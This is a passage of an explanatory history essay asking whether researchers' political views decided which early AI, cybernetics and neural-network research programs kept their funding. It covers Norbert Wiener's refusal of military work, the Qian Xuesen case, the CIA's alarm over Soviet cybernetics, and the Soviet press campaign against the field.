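# How researchers' politics has shaped which AI research was funded and survived

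## What would show that politics decided the fate of a research program?

Since research on machines that reason, learn or regulate themselves began in earnest in the 1940s, it has depended on money from governments, armed services, foundations, companies and a few rich individuals. These funders have mostly asked whether the work was good and whether they had a use for it. At times they have also asked about the researchers' politics, including what causes they had joined, what they thought of a war and where they came from. Participants and historians have blamed such questions for the decline of more than one field. The claim is hard to check because a field that lost its funding usually had technical problems as well.

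Here, a patron is whoever pays for research over a period of years. A research program is a line of work with shared methods and goals that several people pursue for years and that can continue without any one of them. A researcher's political alignment means their political views, memberships and loyalties, either those they actually have or those a patron believes they have. This use of "alignment" is unrelated to AI alignment research.

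### Four lines of research

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication, especially feedback, in machines, animals and societies. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave it that name in a 1948 book. A thermostat, for example, uses feedback when it measures a room's temperature and turns the heating on or off in response. Cyberneticians often built their ideas as hardware. Asaro's *Heinz von Foerster and the Bio-Computing Movements of the 1960s* describes the Numarete, a $1,200 machine that the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois built in 1961. Simple circuits compared neighboring cells in its grid of 144 photocells to find the edges of shadows. The machine used the number of edges to count the objects on the grid, whatever their position, in a fifth of a second.

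Symbolic AI builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules that a program manipulates. Its founding document, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), requested money for a summer of initial work on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. By the time the summer project began in 1956, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had written an early example, the Logic Theorist. It searched for proofs in formal logic, using rules of thumb to avoid trying every possibility, and proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics.

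Connectionism uses networks of simple units whose connections change in strength with experience. Today's neural networks descend from it. The leading connectionist program of the late 1950s was the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron. During training, a fixed rule adjusts the perceptron's connections when its output is wrong. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes its public debut in July 1958, when Rosenblatt and the US Office of Naval Research (ONR) demonstrated a simulated perceptron in Washington. It correctly classified 97 of 100 squares by whether they were on the left or the right of a field. Newspapers made this ability sound broader than it was. The perceptron sorted images by how much they overlapped, so it could not have told squares from triangles scattered over the same field.

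These three approaches were not yet rival camps. The Dartmouth proposal listed "neuron nets" among its topics, and Marvin Minsky, later the perceptron's best-known critic, had written his doctoral thesis on them. Minsky, Rosenblatt, Newell, Simon and the cybernetician Warren McCulloch all attended the same conference on self-organizing systems in 1959. A funder that year was choosing among people who knew one another's work, and the labels in later histories can make the choice look more deliberate than it was.

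Alignment research is much younger. It tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and to detect when they do not. Small groups began working on it in the early 2000s, and AI companies began hiring for it in the mid-2010s. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognize but hard to specify in code. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. From about 900 such choices, the system learned to score the robot's movements, and then learned movements that scored higher.

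### Patrons and their tests

Early computers cost more than a university department could spend. The IBM 704 that ran the perceptron demonstration belonged to the US Weather Bureau and had cost $2 million. The National Research Council estimated in *Funding a Revolution* (1999) that the government provided roughly three quarters of the funding for the American computer field before 1960. It also reported that federal money made up the vast majority of funding for university computing research. The work was also slow to produce anything that customers would buy. Dragon Systems released a continuous dictation program in 1997 using methods that went back directly to research at Carnegie Mellon University between 1971 and 1975.

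The patrons differed a good deal in purpose and scale. Military research offices came first in the United States: ONR in 1946, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research in 1950, and in 1958 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which the government set up after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The Atomic Energy Commission bought and built computers for weapons design. Bell Laboratories and IBM employed some of the founders of AI. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the Rockefeller Foundation supported both Wiener's work on feedback in the human body and the Dartmouth meeting. In the Soviet Union, the state was effectively the only patron. Alignment research has drawn heavily on wealthy donors and on the AI companies themselves.

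The more money a program needs, the more damage one funder's refusal can do. Marvin Denicoff, an ONR official, told Olazaran that in the 1960s ONR could offer a project about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. A program that needed a large machine therefore had to get its money from ARPA. A project could survive the loss of one funder if others were rich enough to support it. ONR planned to cut funding for Whirlwind, an early MIT computer, from $1.15 million a year to $250,000 in 1951, but the project survived because the Air Force wanted it for air defense.

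A patron's decision can turn on politics in different ways, and it helps to ask which test the patron applied.

A test of the person turns on who the researcher is: views, associations, nationality or former employer. In 1954 the US government took away the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime atomic bomb laboratory. (A clearance is official permission to see classified information, and it follows a check of a person's background and loyalties.)

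One way to test whether politics decided a research program's fate is to examine the political associations of its theory, field or label, regardless of who works on it. In the early 1950s, for example, Soviet critics condemned cybernetics as a "reactionary pseudoscience" (Gerovitch, *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*, 2002).

Under a test of use, funding depends on whether the work serves the funder's purposes. For example, the Mansfield Amendment, a clause in the US defense authorization for fiscal 1970, limited Pentagon research money to work directly related to a military function.

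In practice these tests overlap. Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment during the Vietnam War, amid public concern about the military's hold on academic science, so its origin was political. Yet it required projects to be judged by their military use, so a pacifist and a hawk with the same proposal should have received the same answer. Conversely, a researcher who refuses military work on principle will fail a military funder's test of use, but the refusal is itself political. An agency staffing a classified project may also turn down a scientist who lacks a clearance and truthfully describe the decision as practical.

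One way to distinguish these tests is to ask what change would have reversed the decision. If the same proposal from a colleague with safer opinions would have been funded, the patron was judging the person. If the same mathematics under another name would have been approved, the patron objected to the idea. If a plausible military or commercial application would have been enough, the patron cared about use, however much anyone disliked the applicant. The answer has to come from the details of each case, and sometimes more than one of these changes would have reversed the decision.

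### Other reasons why programs lose their money

Poor results are the obvious alternative explanation to politics, though people often dispute whether the results were poor. In 1971 ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to developing computer programs that could understand continuous speech. One of them, Carnegie Mellon's HARPY, came close to the original goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled the details of the testing at the outset, and some of the agency's managers concluded that the effort had failed. According to the National Research Council, whose account doesn't mention anyone's political opinions, ARPA ended the effort without the planned follow-on and returned to large-scale speech research only in 1984.

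Technical results seem able to stop a line of research on their own. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford badly wanted neural networks to work, and tried to train networks with more than one layer of adjustable connections. They "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded," Widrow told Olazaran, a sociologist of science, and the group moved its methods to antennas and signal processing. No opponent had to persuade them, because the mathematics they needed did not yet exist. Olazaran would object to treating results as a separate cause. On this view, a scientific controversy establishes which side is technically superior, so superiority cannot explain who won. That seems too strong, given what happened to Widrow's group.

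A lack of suitable hardware could also hold back a research program. Marshall Yovits, who handled Rosenblatt's funding at ONR, thought that a large perceptron would have been pointless with the components then available, even if someone had found the money. Hardware limits hurt some approaches more than others. McCarthy and colleagues, who intended to write programs, had judged in 1955 that the main obstacle was a lack of good programs rather than machine capacity. The spread of digital computers then put builders of special machines at a disadvantage. Asaro points out that a laboratory could copy a simulation from a tape, whereas anyone who wanted to extend the work on the Numarete first had to spend months building one.

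The influence of personal connections is harder to distinguish from that of political views, partly because people call both "politics". Asaro attributes the split between AI, cybernetics and neural networks in the 1960s partly to "political struggles over funding". Such struggles occur in every science. Laboratories lobby and disparage one another, and the winners may owe a great deal to a friend at the funding agency, even when researchers' political views play no part. If ARPA favored MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford because its managers knew and trusted the people there, that was patronage, and perhaps unfair. It would be political alignment only if the trust depended on political views.

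Finally, a program can lose funding because money is tight for every field. Growth in US science funding slowed markedly from about 1965. Denicoff believed that even without a general cut, a funding program gets 80 or 90 percent of its progress within a few years, after which new and exciting fields displace older ones. A program can also lose money over an unrelated dispute. The National Bureau of Standards built one of the first working stored-program computers in the United States, then lost much of its research money in the mid-1950s, in part because of a controversy over battery additives. That controversy was political, but it had nothing to do with computing or the politics of the computing researchers.

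### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence is a document in which the person who made the decision explains it. The Rockefeller Foundation's file on the Dartmouth meeting contains a good example. John McCarthy had asked for $13,500 for two months. Robert Morison, the foundation's director for biological and medical research, offered $7,500 for five weeks, and explained in a letter of November 1955 that the new field was "still difficult to grasp very clearly" and deserved "a modest gamble". Morison's reason was intellectual caution, and nothing in the letter suggests a political motive.

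If there had been a political reason, though, an official would have been very unlikely to state it in a courteous letter to the applicant, so its absence from such letters proves little. Internal memoranda, minutes and security files are better sources. Testimony also has weaknesses. Olazaran interviewed American researchers and officials in 1989, 25 years after many of the events, when neural networks were back in fashion and everyone knew how things had turned out. Funders have an interest in remembering that their reasons were scientifically sound, and researchers who lost their grants have an interest in remembering some other reason. Denicoff had often heard from such researchers that they would have succeeded with one more year and another million dollars.

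Comparing programs guards against both kinds of hindsight. If two programs have similar methods, results and costs but their leaders differ in political alignment, and only the politically suspect one loses its funding, politics is a serious candidate for the cause. If both lose funding together, the cause is probably something they shared. American neural network research comes fairly close to this arrangement, since groups at Cornell, Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked on similar machines in the early 1960s. No two programs match exactly, so someone arguing for a particular cause can always point to a difference.

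Timing can rule out explanations more reliably than it can establish them. Money for SRI's neural network project ran out in 1966, three years before Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, so the amendment cannot have ended it. A political explanation is stronger when a patron reverses course right after a purge, an election or a change of leader, with no technical result in between. Soviet cybernetics, for example, regained its reputation with the political thaw under Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor. ONR revoked its support for the Illinois laboratory "suddenly and unexpectedly" in 1963, in Asaro's words, but suddenness alone is weak evidence of a political motive, because cuts made for budget reasons can be as abrupt as those made for security reasons.

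All of this evidence has to concern the research program rather than just the researcher's career. Politics can wreck a career and leave the program intact. It can also fail to stop either. Rosenblatt never received a security clearance, but ONR worked with him anyway. At SRI, the program ended but the people prospered, because Charles Rosen's group moved from neural networks to Shakey, a robot in the symbolic tradition. To show that politics decided a program's fate, one has to show that other people could not or would not continue the work, and that the political decision was the reason. This is easier to show for a program that depended on one leader and one patron, where losing either might be enough to end it.

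The surviving record is also a skewed sample. A famous scientist who got into trouble with the authorities leaves letters, biographers and perhaps a thick police file. Programs that lost leave much less. Olazaran had trouble finding out who paid for Rosenblatt's work in the later 1960s, and Asaro found the Illinois laboratory largely forgotten even in its home town. The people who write the history tend to come from the programs that survived. Heinz von Foerster, who ran the Illinois laboratory, made a similar point about evolution in 1962. Asaro quotes him as saying that only the descendants can tell the tale, and "they will always tell a success story". Seymour Papert, an MIT mathematician and Minsky's co-author, complained in *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the Daily Papert site, that the standard history of connectionism had turned into a fairy tale about two sisters, in which he was a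 character.

The known cases can mislead in both directions. Celebrated victims make political interference look more common and more decisive than it was. But interference can also look rarer than it was, because histories of the field omit unknown applicants whom a patron rejected for their political associations before their first grant, as well as students who expected rejection and never applied. The known cases can show that politics was able to end a program and how it did so, but not how often this happened.

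## Did Norbert Wiener's politics cost American cybernetics its money?

Norbert Wiener's politics probably did more to deprive cybernetics of its most famous advocate than to reduce its funding. Wiener, who had named the field, announced in a national magazine that he would not help the military, and the FBI watched him. Military offices still went on paying for a good deal of cybernetic research. The field was in decline by the late 1960s, and several writers have connected that decline to Wiener's refusal and the FBI's surveillance.

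### From anti-aircraft guns to the Macy conferences

Cybernetics began as weapons research. In September 1940, during the German bombing of Britain, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, to volunteer, as Najafi and Galison (2003) recount in *The Ontology of the Enemy*. He and the engineer Julian Bigelow then designed a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes time to arrive, so gunners have to fire at the place where the aircraft will be. They know only its track so far, and the pilot will swerve while the shell is in the air. Wiener treated the swerving as a statistical problem. In his earlier work in pure mathematics, he had found a rigorous way to reason about families of irregular curves, and he used it to work out the best prediction from the past track.

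The Army chose a simpler system from Bell Laboratories over Wiener's. According to the physicist Freeman Dyson in The New York Review of Books in 2005, the Army needed something it could mass-produce quickly. That reason was practical, and Wiener was an enthusiastic contributor to the war effort at the time.

The project led Wiener to a larger idea, that ordinary physical causes could explain purposeful behavior. He published it in a 1943 paper with Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. In the same year, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a network of neurons mathematically. Ten conferences in New York between 1946 and 1953, chaired by McCulloch, brought these lines of work together. Wiener, the mathematician John von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson all attended. According to *A Brief History of Cybernetics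 in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008), the conferences were titled "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems" until Wiener's book appeared and Heinz von Foerster suggested putting "Cybernetics" in front.

The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a private body, paid for the conferences, so the field's central meetings did not depend on the Pentagon. The conferences also did less to found a discipline than their later fame suggests. According to a history on the American Society for Cybernetics website, there is little evidence that even the regular participants were consciously trying to create a new field.

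### What Wiener refused

After the war, a Boeing researcher working on guided missiles asked Wiener for a paper he had written for the National Defense Research Committee. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels*. He wrote that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made it clear that providing scientific information was not necessarily an innocent act. He saw no practical use for guided missiles except to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately.

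Wiener's refusal was more limited than is often assumed. The paper belonged to the government, and he told the Boeing man that he was free to ask the government for it. Since anyone who tried hard enough could get the material, Wiener could "only protest pro forma" about his past work. As for new work, he meant to keep back anything that could do harm if "irresponsible militarists" got hold of it. He wrote nothing about research grants, and he left other scientists to make their own decisions. In 1949 he still published a technical book on predicting time series, with engineering applications. According to *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* (Triclot, 2006), Wiener gave up on silence because he came to think that others would soon reach the same results and might care less about the consequences, so publicity was safer.

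From then on, Wiener avoided money from government agencies or corporations that might compromise his independence, the historian Steve Heims writes in his introduction to a later edition of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He also resigned from the National Academy of Sciences. But he stayed at MIT, which had many military contracts, so he never separated himself from them completely. According to Triclot, he also left computing, where most of the money was military, to work on prostheses for disabled people. This move, which he chose himself, is the clearest effect of his politics on his research.

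MacTutor, a history of mathematics site, reports that security authorities watched Wiener because he paid no attention to the nationality of the people he talked to. In *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), the historian Slava Gerovitch attributes the FBI's interest to Wiener's pacifism. In the 1950 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener compared the FBI to the Soviet secret police and described loyalty oaths for teachers and congressional investigations as a new inquisition. Most of that criticism is missing from the 1954 edition. Heims isn't surprised that a publisher would have wanted a different emphasis in the year of the Oppenheimer hearings, though Wiener must have agreed to the changes.

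Wiener's friend Dirk Struik, a Marxist mathematician at MIT, fared much worse than he did. Herbert Philbrick testified that Struik had lectured at secret Communist cell meetings, as Time reported in *The Struik Case*. Struik told reporters he did not belong to the party, but declined to answer the question before the House Un-American Activities Committee. In 1951 a Massachusetts grand jury indicted him for conspiracy. MIT suspended him with pay, and he did not return to teaching until after the case collapsed in 1956.

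So a professor at Wiener's institution could lose years of teaching over his politics, and Wiener's younger colleagues would have noticed. But Struik worked on geometry and the history of mathematics, and his case involved no decision about cybernetics. Wiener kept his chair, and in 1964 the government he had criticized for 17 years gave him the National Medal of Science.

### The case that his politics starved the field

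A famous founder can bring military research money to a new field by sitting on committees, recommending younger people and building a center. Wiener would not do this. According to Heims, his views and his open refusal of military work offended or embarrassed most of his scientific colleagues, who took him seriously only as a mathematician.

In their 2005 biography of Wiener, *Dark Hero of the Information Age*, Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman quote von Foerster, who ran the Biological Computer Laboratory in Illinois. He recalled that "they" had wanted to chase cybernetics out as fast as they could, but added, "It was not suppressed, but they neglected it." Gerovitch quotes the remark in Baltic Worlds and concludes that the FBI's attention cast suspicion on Wiener's ideas and that the field's later association with communism made federal funding harder to get.

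Von Foerster knew the funding agencies well, but his own laboratory had lost federal support, so he had a stake in the explanation. Neglect is also hard to document, because an agency that never considers funding a field has no applications to reject. Still, neither his remark nor Gerovitch's essay identifies a grant that an agency refused because of Wiener.

Wiener would probably also have been a poor fundraiser whatever his politics. He suffered depressions that lasted for months, and he traveled constantly, partly to keep them away. Dyson reports that colleagues who valued their time learned to hide when they saw him coming. He also did not stop others from taking government money. Von Neumann accepted it and began building a computer at Princeton in 1946. Wiener recommended his own wartime partner, Bigelow, who became von Neumann's chief engineer.

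### The break with McCulloch and Pitts

In 1951 Wiener abruptly cut off McCulloch, Pitts and the other young researchers around McCulloch, just as they were coming together at MIT to study how feedback worked in living brains. He wrote an angry letter to MIT's president and never worked with anyone in the group again, and McCulloch never learned why.

Conway and Siegelman trace the break to Wiener's wife, Margaret. In their account, she told Wiener that young men in McCulloch's group had seduced the couple's daughter Barbara some years earlier, and he believed her without checking. Brown (2006), reviewing their biography, *Dark Hero of the Information Age*, finds the argument compelling. He also reports their larger claim that the break ended cybernetics as a unified field.

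The evidence for what caused the break is thin, though nobody seems to dispute that it happened and that it hurt. Dyson points out that the account of what Margaret said comes from a single informant, Rosenblueth, who told it to others ten years after the event and may have had motives of his own. Margaret had died before the biographers began and could not reply. A niece, Hope Franklin O'Neill, objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books to the biography's heavy reliance on "notoriously subjective personal interviews".

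According to Brown, Margaret Wiener hated McCulloch partly for his liberal politics, and also for his drinking and freewheeling life. Dyson describes her as a fervent admirer of Hitler. But she did not fund research. If the biographers are right, a family quarrel divided the leading cyberneticians at MIT, and it would have done so even if the FBI had never heard of Norbert Wiener.

### The money that kept coming

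The researchers Wiener abandoned kept their military support. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts published *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*. They had recorded from single fibers in a frog's optic nerve and found that the eye itself sorts much of the visual information. Some fibers responded to small dark objects that moved across the view like a fly. The paper acknowledges support from the Army, the Navy and the Air Force.

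Other money came under new names, including "self-organizing systems" and "bionics". Marshall Yovits of ONR co-edited the proceedings of two conferences on self-organizing systems, published in 1960 and 1962. Von Foerster held another in Illinois in 1961, and an invitation made there brought the British cybernetician Ross Ashby to his laboratory. Military grants largely funded that laboratory. The Air Force promoted bionics, the design of machines on principles taken from living things, and held a symposium on it in Dayton, Ohio, in 1960. Feedback and control engineering, Wiener's own part of the subject, became a branch of electrical engineering, and the armed services could hardly have built guided missiles without it.

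This pattern could have arisen because agencies turned down proposals for using the word "cybernetics", but the biographers' evidence includes no such cases. The new names were also more precise. An official who wanted machines that adapt to their surroundings learned more from "self-organizing systems" than from a word that covered thermostats, brains and the business cycle. And the old name could still attract funding. Umpleby notes that a National Science Foundation grant helped to establish the *Journal of Cybernetics* in the 1960s.

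### Why the field came apart

Ronald Kline, a historian of technology, gives the fullest account of the decline in *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015). He dates a "cybernetics craze" to the 1950s and the field's decline to the 1960s, according to the review *Information, cybernetics and the second industrial revolution*. These dates fit poorly with the political explanation. If Wiener's letter or the FBI's attention had deprived the field of money, it should have declined around 1950, when loyalty investigations were at their height and Wiener was most outspoken, but it was in fashion then.

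Ronald Kline's history presents cybernetics as a hybrid that existed between and within established disciplines. The British Society for Literature and Science's review, *Kline, Ronald R, The Cybernetics Moment*, describes how the vision of a "universal science", which Kline somewhat reluctantly attributes to Wiener, spread through the social sciences in the 1950s. Herbert Simon, the psychologist George Miller, the political scientist Karl Deutsch and the sociologist Talcott Parsons each built a different cybernetic model for the needs of his own discipline. A reviewer for Technology and Society concludes from the book that grants from private foundations and the National Science Foundation were critical to whether new disciplines formed, and adds that such funding follows trends. This makes funders' preferences important, but not necessarily political.

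Umpleby, who trained at the Illinois laboratory, suggests that the movement broke up after the Macy conferences because it had never come together. He counts roughly four traditions. One became computer science and AI, and another became systems engineering. McCulloch's successors studied how observers construct their knowledge, and Bateson and Mead's worked in anthropology and family therapy. The first two traditions joined growing university departments and had little need to call their work cybernetics. The people who kept the name set up a few degree programs, most of which closed when their founders retired or died, because American universities hire and promote by discipline. Mead had also complained, at a conference of the American Society for Cybernetics in the late 1960s, that "the whole thing fragmented."

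Dyson offers a technical explanation. Wiener understood digital machines early, and argued in a 1940 memorandum that computers should be digital. But his mathematics, his work on aiming guns and his interest in nerves and hormones led him to write about quantities that vary continuously, such as voltages. In 1948 Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories published a theory of communication in digital terms that engineers found much easier to apply. Digital computers then became dominant, and engineers learned Shannon's theory instead of Wiener's. This explains much of the decline in Wiener's own influence. But it doesn't fit McCulloch and Pitts, whose model neurons were logical elements from the start, yet whose work did no better at holding the field together.

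Wiener's politics may still have mattered a little. Triclot argues that Wiener wanted cybernetics to be a more democratic kind of science, free of military secrecy and of administrators who split up the work, and that the split between cybernetics and AI in the mid-1950s makes no sense without that background. He adds that this is only part of the explanation, which seems about right. If Wiener had been on good terms with the Pentagon, he might have kept some of the engineers and brain researchers in one building, but he would still have had to persuade the universities to hire them.

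### Qian Xuesen

Unlike Wiener, who turned the military away, Qian Xuesen (also spelled Tsien Hsue-shen) was rejected by it. Qian had come from China to study in 1935, helped start the California rocket research that became the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and held a security clearance for wartime work. In June 1950 the government revoked his clearance, alleging that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the late 1930s, which Qian denied. He prepared to leave for China that summer, but immigration officers detained him for about two weeks in September. For the next five years, the government pursued contradictory policies, ordering his deportation as a Communist while forbidding him to leave because of what he knew.

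Qian stayed at the California Institute of Technology without access to secret projects, and wrote a textbook, *Engineering Cybernetics* (1954). He kept the parts of Wiener's subject that engineers could use to design controlled and guided systems, and left out the speculation about society. The book covers servomechanisms, noise filtering and rocket guidance. Its last chapters cover Ashby's machines that reorganize themselves to stay stable, and von Neumann's work on getting reliable results from unreliable parts.

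Qian sailed from Los Angeles in September 1955, after American and Chinese diplomats began talks in Geneva about citizens each side was holding. In October 1956 China opened a missile research academy with Qian as its first director. China launched a copy of a Soviet missile in November 1960 and its first satellite in April 1970. Qian also encouraged Chinese mathematicians to take up control theory, and a Chinese edition of his book appeared in 1958.

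Few cases in the history of the field separate a researcher's politics from his work as clearly as Qian's. The military had valued his work, and a colleague with the same skills and a less politically suspect past would have kept the clearance. Yet American research on guidance and control continued without him, because it had many other able people and a very rich funder. Qian made much more difference in China, which had few people with his experience, though Soviet missiles and advisers also contributed greatly to the early program.

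### The scare in Washington

By the early 1960s Soviet officials had gone from condemning cybernetics to promoting it, and the Central Intelligence Agency set up a branch under the analyst John Ford to study the Soviet work. On October 15, 1962, Ford gave an informal talk on it at the house of the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, with Attorney General Robert Kennedy among the guests. News of the Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Gerovitch, who tells the story in Baltic Worlds, writes that officials asked for more even as the crisis unfolded. On October 20 the presidential aide Arthur Schlesinger warned Robert Kennedy that by 1970 the Soviet Union might be running whole industries with self-teaching computers, and that "we are finished" if Americans continued to neglect cybernetics.

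In November the president asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to compare the two countries' efforts. Wiesner came from MIT and regarded Wiener as his mentor, so Wiener's reputation clearly had not kept Wiesner from influence at that level. The panel he appointed met several times in 1963 and reported that the CIA's document was a fairy story. One member, the economist Kenneth Arrow, thought that Soviet mathematical planning was no more than American corporations were already doing for themselves. Simon, who also took part, recalled that the panel had been "too honest". If it had called the Soviet project dangerous, he wrote, American AI research would have had all the money it could use for years.

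The panel was right about the facts. The Moscow institute that was supposed to be designing a national computer network did not receive its first computer until 1967. The warnings continued anyway. In February 1964 the CIA sent a secret report on Soviet cybernetics to about a hundred officials. Levien and Maron (1964) wrote *Cybernetics and its development in the Soviet Union* for the RAND Corporation, partly to inform officials and military readers who had noticed the Soviet interest in cybernetics. In another report that year, the CIA explained that Soviet scientists pursued artificial intelligence under the general heading of cybernetics. An American official alarmed by Soviet cybernetics could therefore respond by funding American AI.

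The American Society for Cybernetics, founded in 1964, the year Wiener died, also owed its existence largely to this Cold War scare. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Coming of (Information) Age Story* states that the CIA created the society, which is probably too strong. Umpleby describes a Washington luncheon club whose members included Ford but also people from the Atomic Energy Commission, IBM and Univac, and the CIA took no official position on Soviet cybernetics.

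Writers disagree about whether the Soviet connection helped or hurt. Umpleby recalls officials who feared falling behind and saw a reason to spend. In Baltic Worlds, Gerovitch argues that the scare drew officials' attention to the interaction of people and computers but made open references to cybernetics suspect. Both reactions are plausible, and different officials may have had them. The large sums went to interactive computing and AI through ARPA, where the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider took charge of a new computing office in October 1962, two weeks before Ford's talk. Licklider had regularly attended Wiener's weekly discussion circle. He won over Pentagon officials by arguing that the problems of military command were really problems of how people and computers work together. The American Society for Cybernetics had no comparable military use to offer and usually had fewer than 400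 members.

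## Why did the Soviet Union condemn cybernetics and then adopt it?

Soviet newspapers and philosophers began attacking cybernetics in 1950, and in 1961 the Communist Party wrote it into its program as one of the sciences that would build communism, though the mathematics had hardly changed. Journalists and philosophers seem to have started the campaign without orders, and the state paid for computers throughout it. The scientists and officers who used those computers for weapons work later made the field respectable. The usual account, that Stalin's government banned the field and ruined Soviet computing and Khrushchev's government then relented, is therefore more accurate about Khrushchev than about Stalin.

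### The campaign in the press

After the Western powers formed NATO in 1949, the party's propaganda department wanted more anti-American material in the press, and editors had to find subjects. In January 1950, *Time* magazine put a drawing of a Harvard computer in military uniform on its cover, with the line "Can Man Build a Superman?" Boris Agapov, science editor of the Moscow *Literary Gazette*, responded in May with an article, "Mark III, a Calculator". He mocked the American excitement about "thinking machines" and the capitalist's dream of replacing workers and soldiers, who might disobey, with obedient robots. He introduced Wiener as an otherwise unknown man who was old, "very fleshy" and smoked cigars. In Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), the historian Slava Gerovitch concludes that Agapov had not read Wiener's *Cybernetics* and that everything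 he knew about the subject came from that issue of *Time*, possibly most of it from the cover.

Nobody in authority had commissioned Agapov's article, but people who worked under Soviet censorship were used to reading the newspapers for hints of official policy. Libraries withdrew Wiener's book from general circulation. The psychologist Mikhail Yaroshevsky also attacked cybernetics in a 1951 collection titled *Against the Philosophizing Henchmen of American and English Imperialism*. Wiener had been criticizing a society based on buying and selling when he wrote that computers were "bound to devalue the human brain". Yaroshevsky took this for contempt and wrote that "semanticists-cannibals" inferred from it that most of humanity must be exterminated. He hadn't read Wiener either, and got much of his argument from Agapov.

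In 1952 Yaroshevsky published "Cybernetics, the 'Science' of Obscurantists" in the *Literary Gazette*. T-invariant, an online science outlet, notes that Agapov sat on the newspaper's editorial board. Similar articles followed, including "The Science of Modern Slaveholders". In October 1953 *Problems of Philosophy*, the leading journal for ideological disputes, published "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?" under the pseudonym "Materialist". The best-remembered attack came in 1954, in the fourth edition of the *Concise Dictionary of Philosophy*. Its entry on cybernetics called the field a "reactionary pseudoscience" that sought to make workers into extensions of the machine and to replace thinking people with machines in both industry and war.

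The Soviet charges against cybernetics contradicted one another. Critics called it mechanistic because it compared living things to machines, and idealist because it treated information as something other than matter. In dialectical materialism, the official philosophy, these were opposite errors. The critics also described cybernetics as both a fake science and an effective weapon of the American military. They either ignored or had never heard of Wiener's public refusal to work for that military.

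### Did anyone order it?

In 1948 Stalin edited the speech in which the agronomist Trofim Lysenko condemned genetics, changing references to "bourgeois" theories into "idealistic" and "reactionary" ones. Historians have found no comparable intervention in cybernetics. Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, reports no direct evidence that Stalin took part in the campaign against it and suggests that he knew little or nothing about the subject. Yuri Zhdanov, who had run the party's science department, later recalled that Stalin "never opposed cybernetics".

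The campaign was also small, with around ten publications. The information theorist Ilya Novik recalled that the philosophers carried it out with "indifference and even fatigue". Gerovitch describes a chain of writers who repeated one another's accusations and added new ones, until cybernetics stood for everything wrong with imperialism. A writer who had to produce anti-American material could attack Wiener at little risk, because Wiener had no Soviet followers in print.

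In *Reefs of Myths*, Shilov (2014) puts more weight on the permanent conflict between Soviet ideologists and scientists, and argues that articles in the central ideological publications amounted to a directive. Whether the leadership had ordered the condemnation probably made little difference to scientists at the time, because someone who read in an official dictionary that cybernetics was a pseudoscience had no way of knowing that the leadership had never discussed it. But the later reversal was easier because the leadership had made no decision, so no leader had to admit a mistake.

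Krushanov (2021), in *К истории кибернетики в СССР* ("On the History of Cybernetics in the USSR"), disputes that Soviet philosophers persecuted cybernetics. Stalin died in March 1953, and while his successors fought for power there was nobody to order a campaign. Krushanov thinks the new editor of *Problems of Philosophy* probably ran the "Materialist" article to mark his arrival. His account is plausible for 1953 but doesn't explain the articles of 1950 to 1952. Krushanov also works at the Institute of Philosophy, so he is defending his own profession.

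Krushanov also repeats a story that Ekaterina Shkabara wrote the notorious dictionary entry. Shkabara was a deputy to Sergei Lebedev, who designed the first Soviet computer. The story comes from an anonymous informant in another author's book, so it isn't reliable, but it isn't absurd either. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union*, Shkabara and a colleague, Lev Dashevskii, denounced Wiener's cybernetics in print while praising their own research, which used cybernetic ideas.

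### Building computers without the word

In January 1950, the month of the *Time* cover and four months before Agapov's article, the Soviet government adopted a secret decree to build two large electronic computers. The Academy of Sciences was to build the BESM, and the Ministry of Machine-Building and Instrument Construction was to build the Strela. At Stalin's request, the decree named the people responsible for each.

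Gerovitch (2001), in *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War*, uses party and academy archives to trace what happened next. In December 1951, Lebedev and a group of 12 designers and 15 technicians completed a smaller machine, the MESM, in Kiev. It was the first working stored-program computer in continental Europe, and mathematicians from the bomb and missile programs soon traveled from Moscow to use it. The Academy's computing institute had only 60 people when it opened in 1948, but by April 1952, during the press campaign, Lebedev's laboratory there alone had almost 150.

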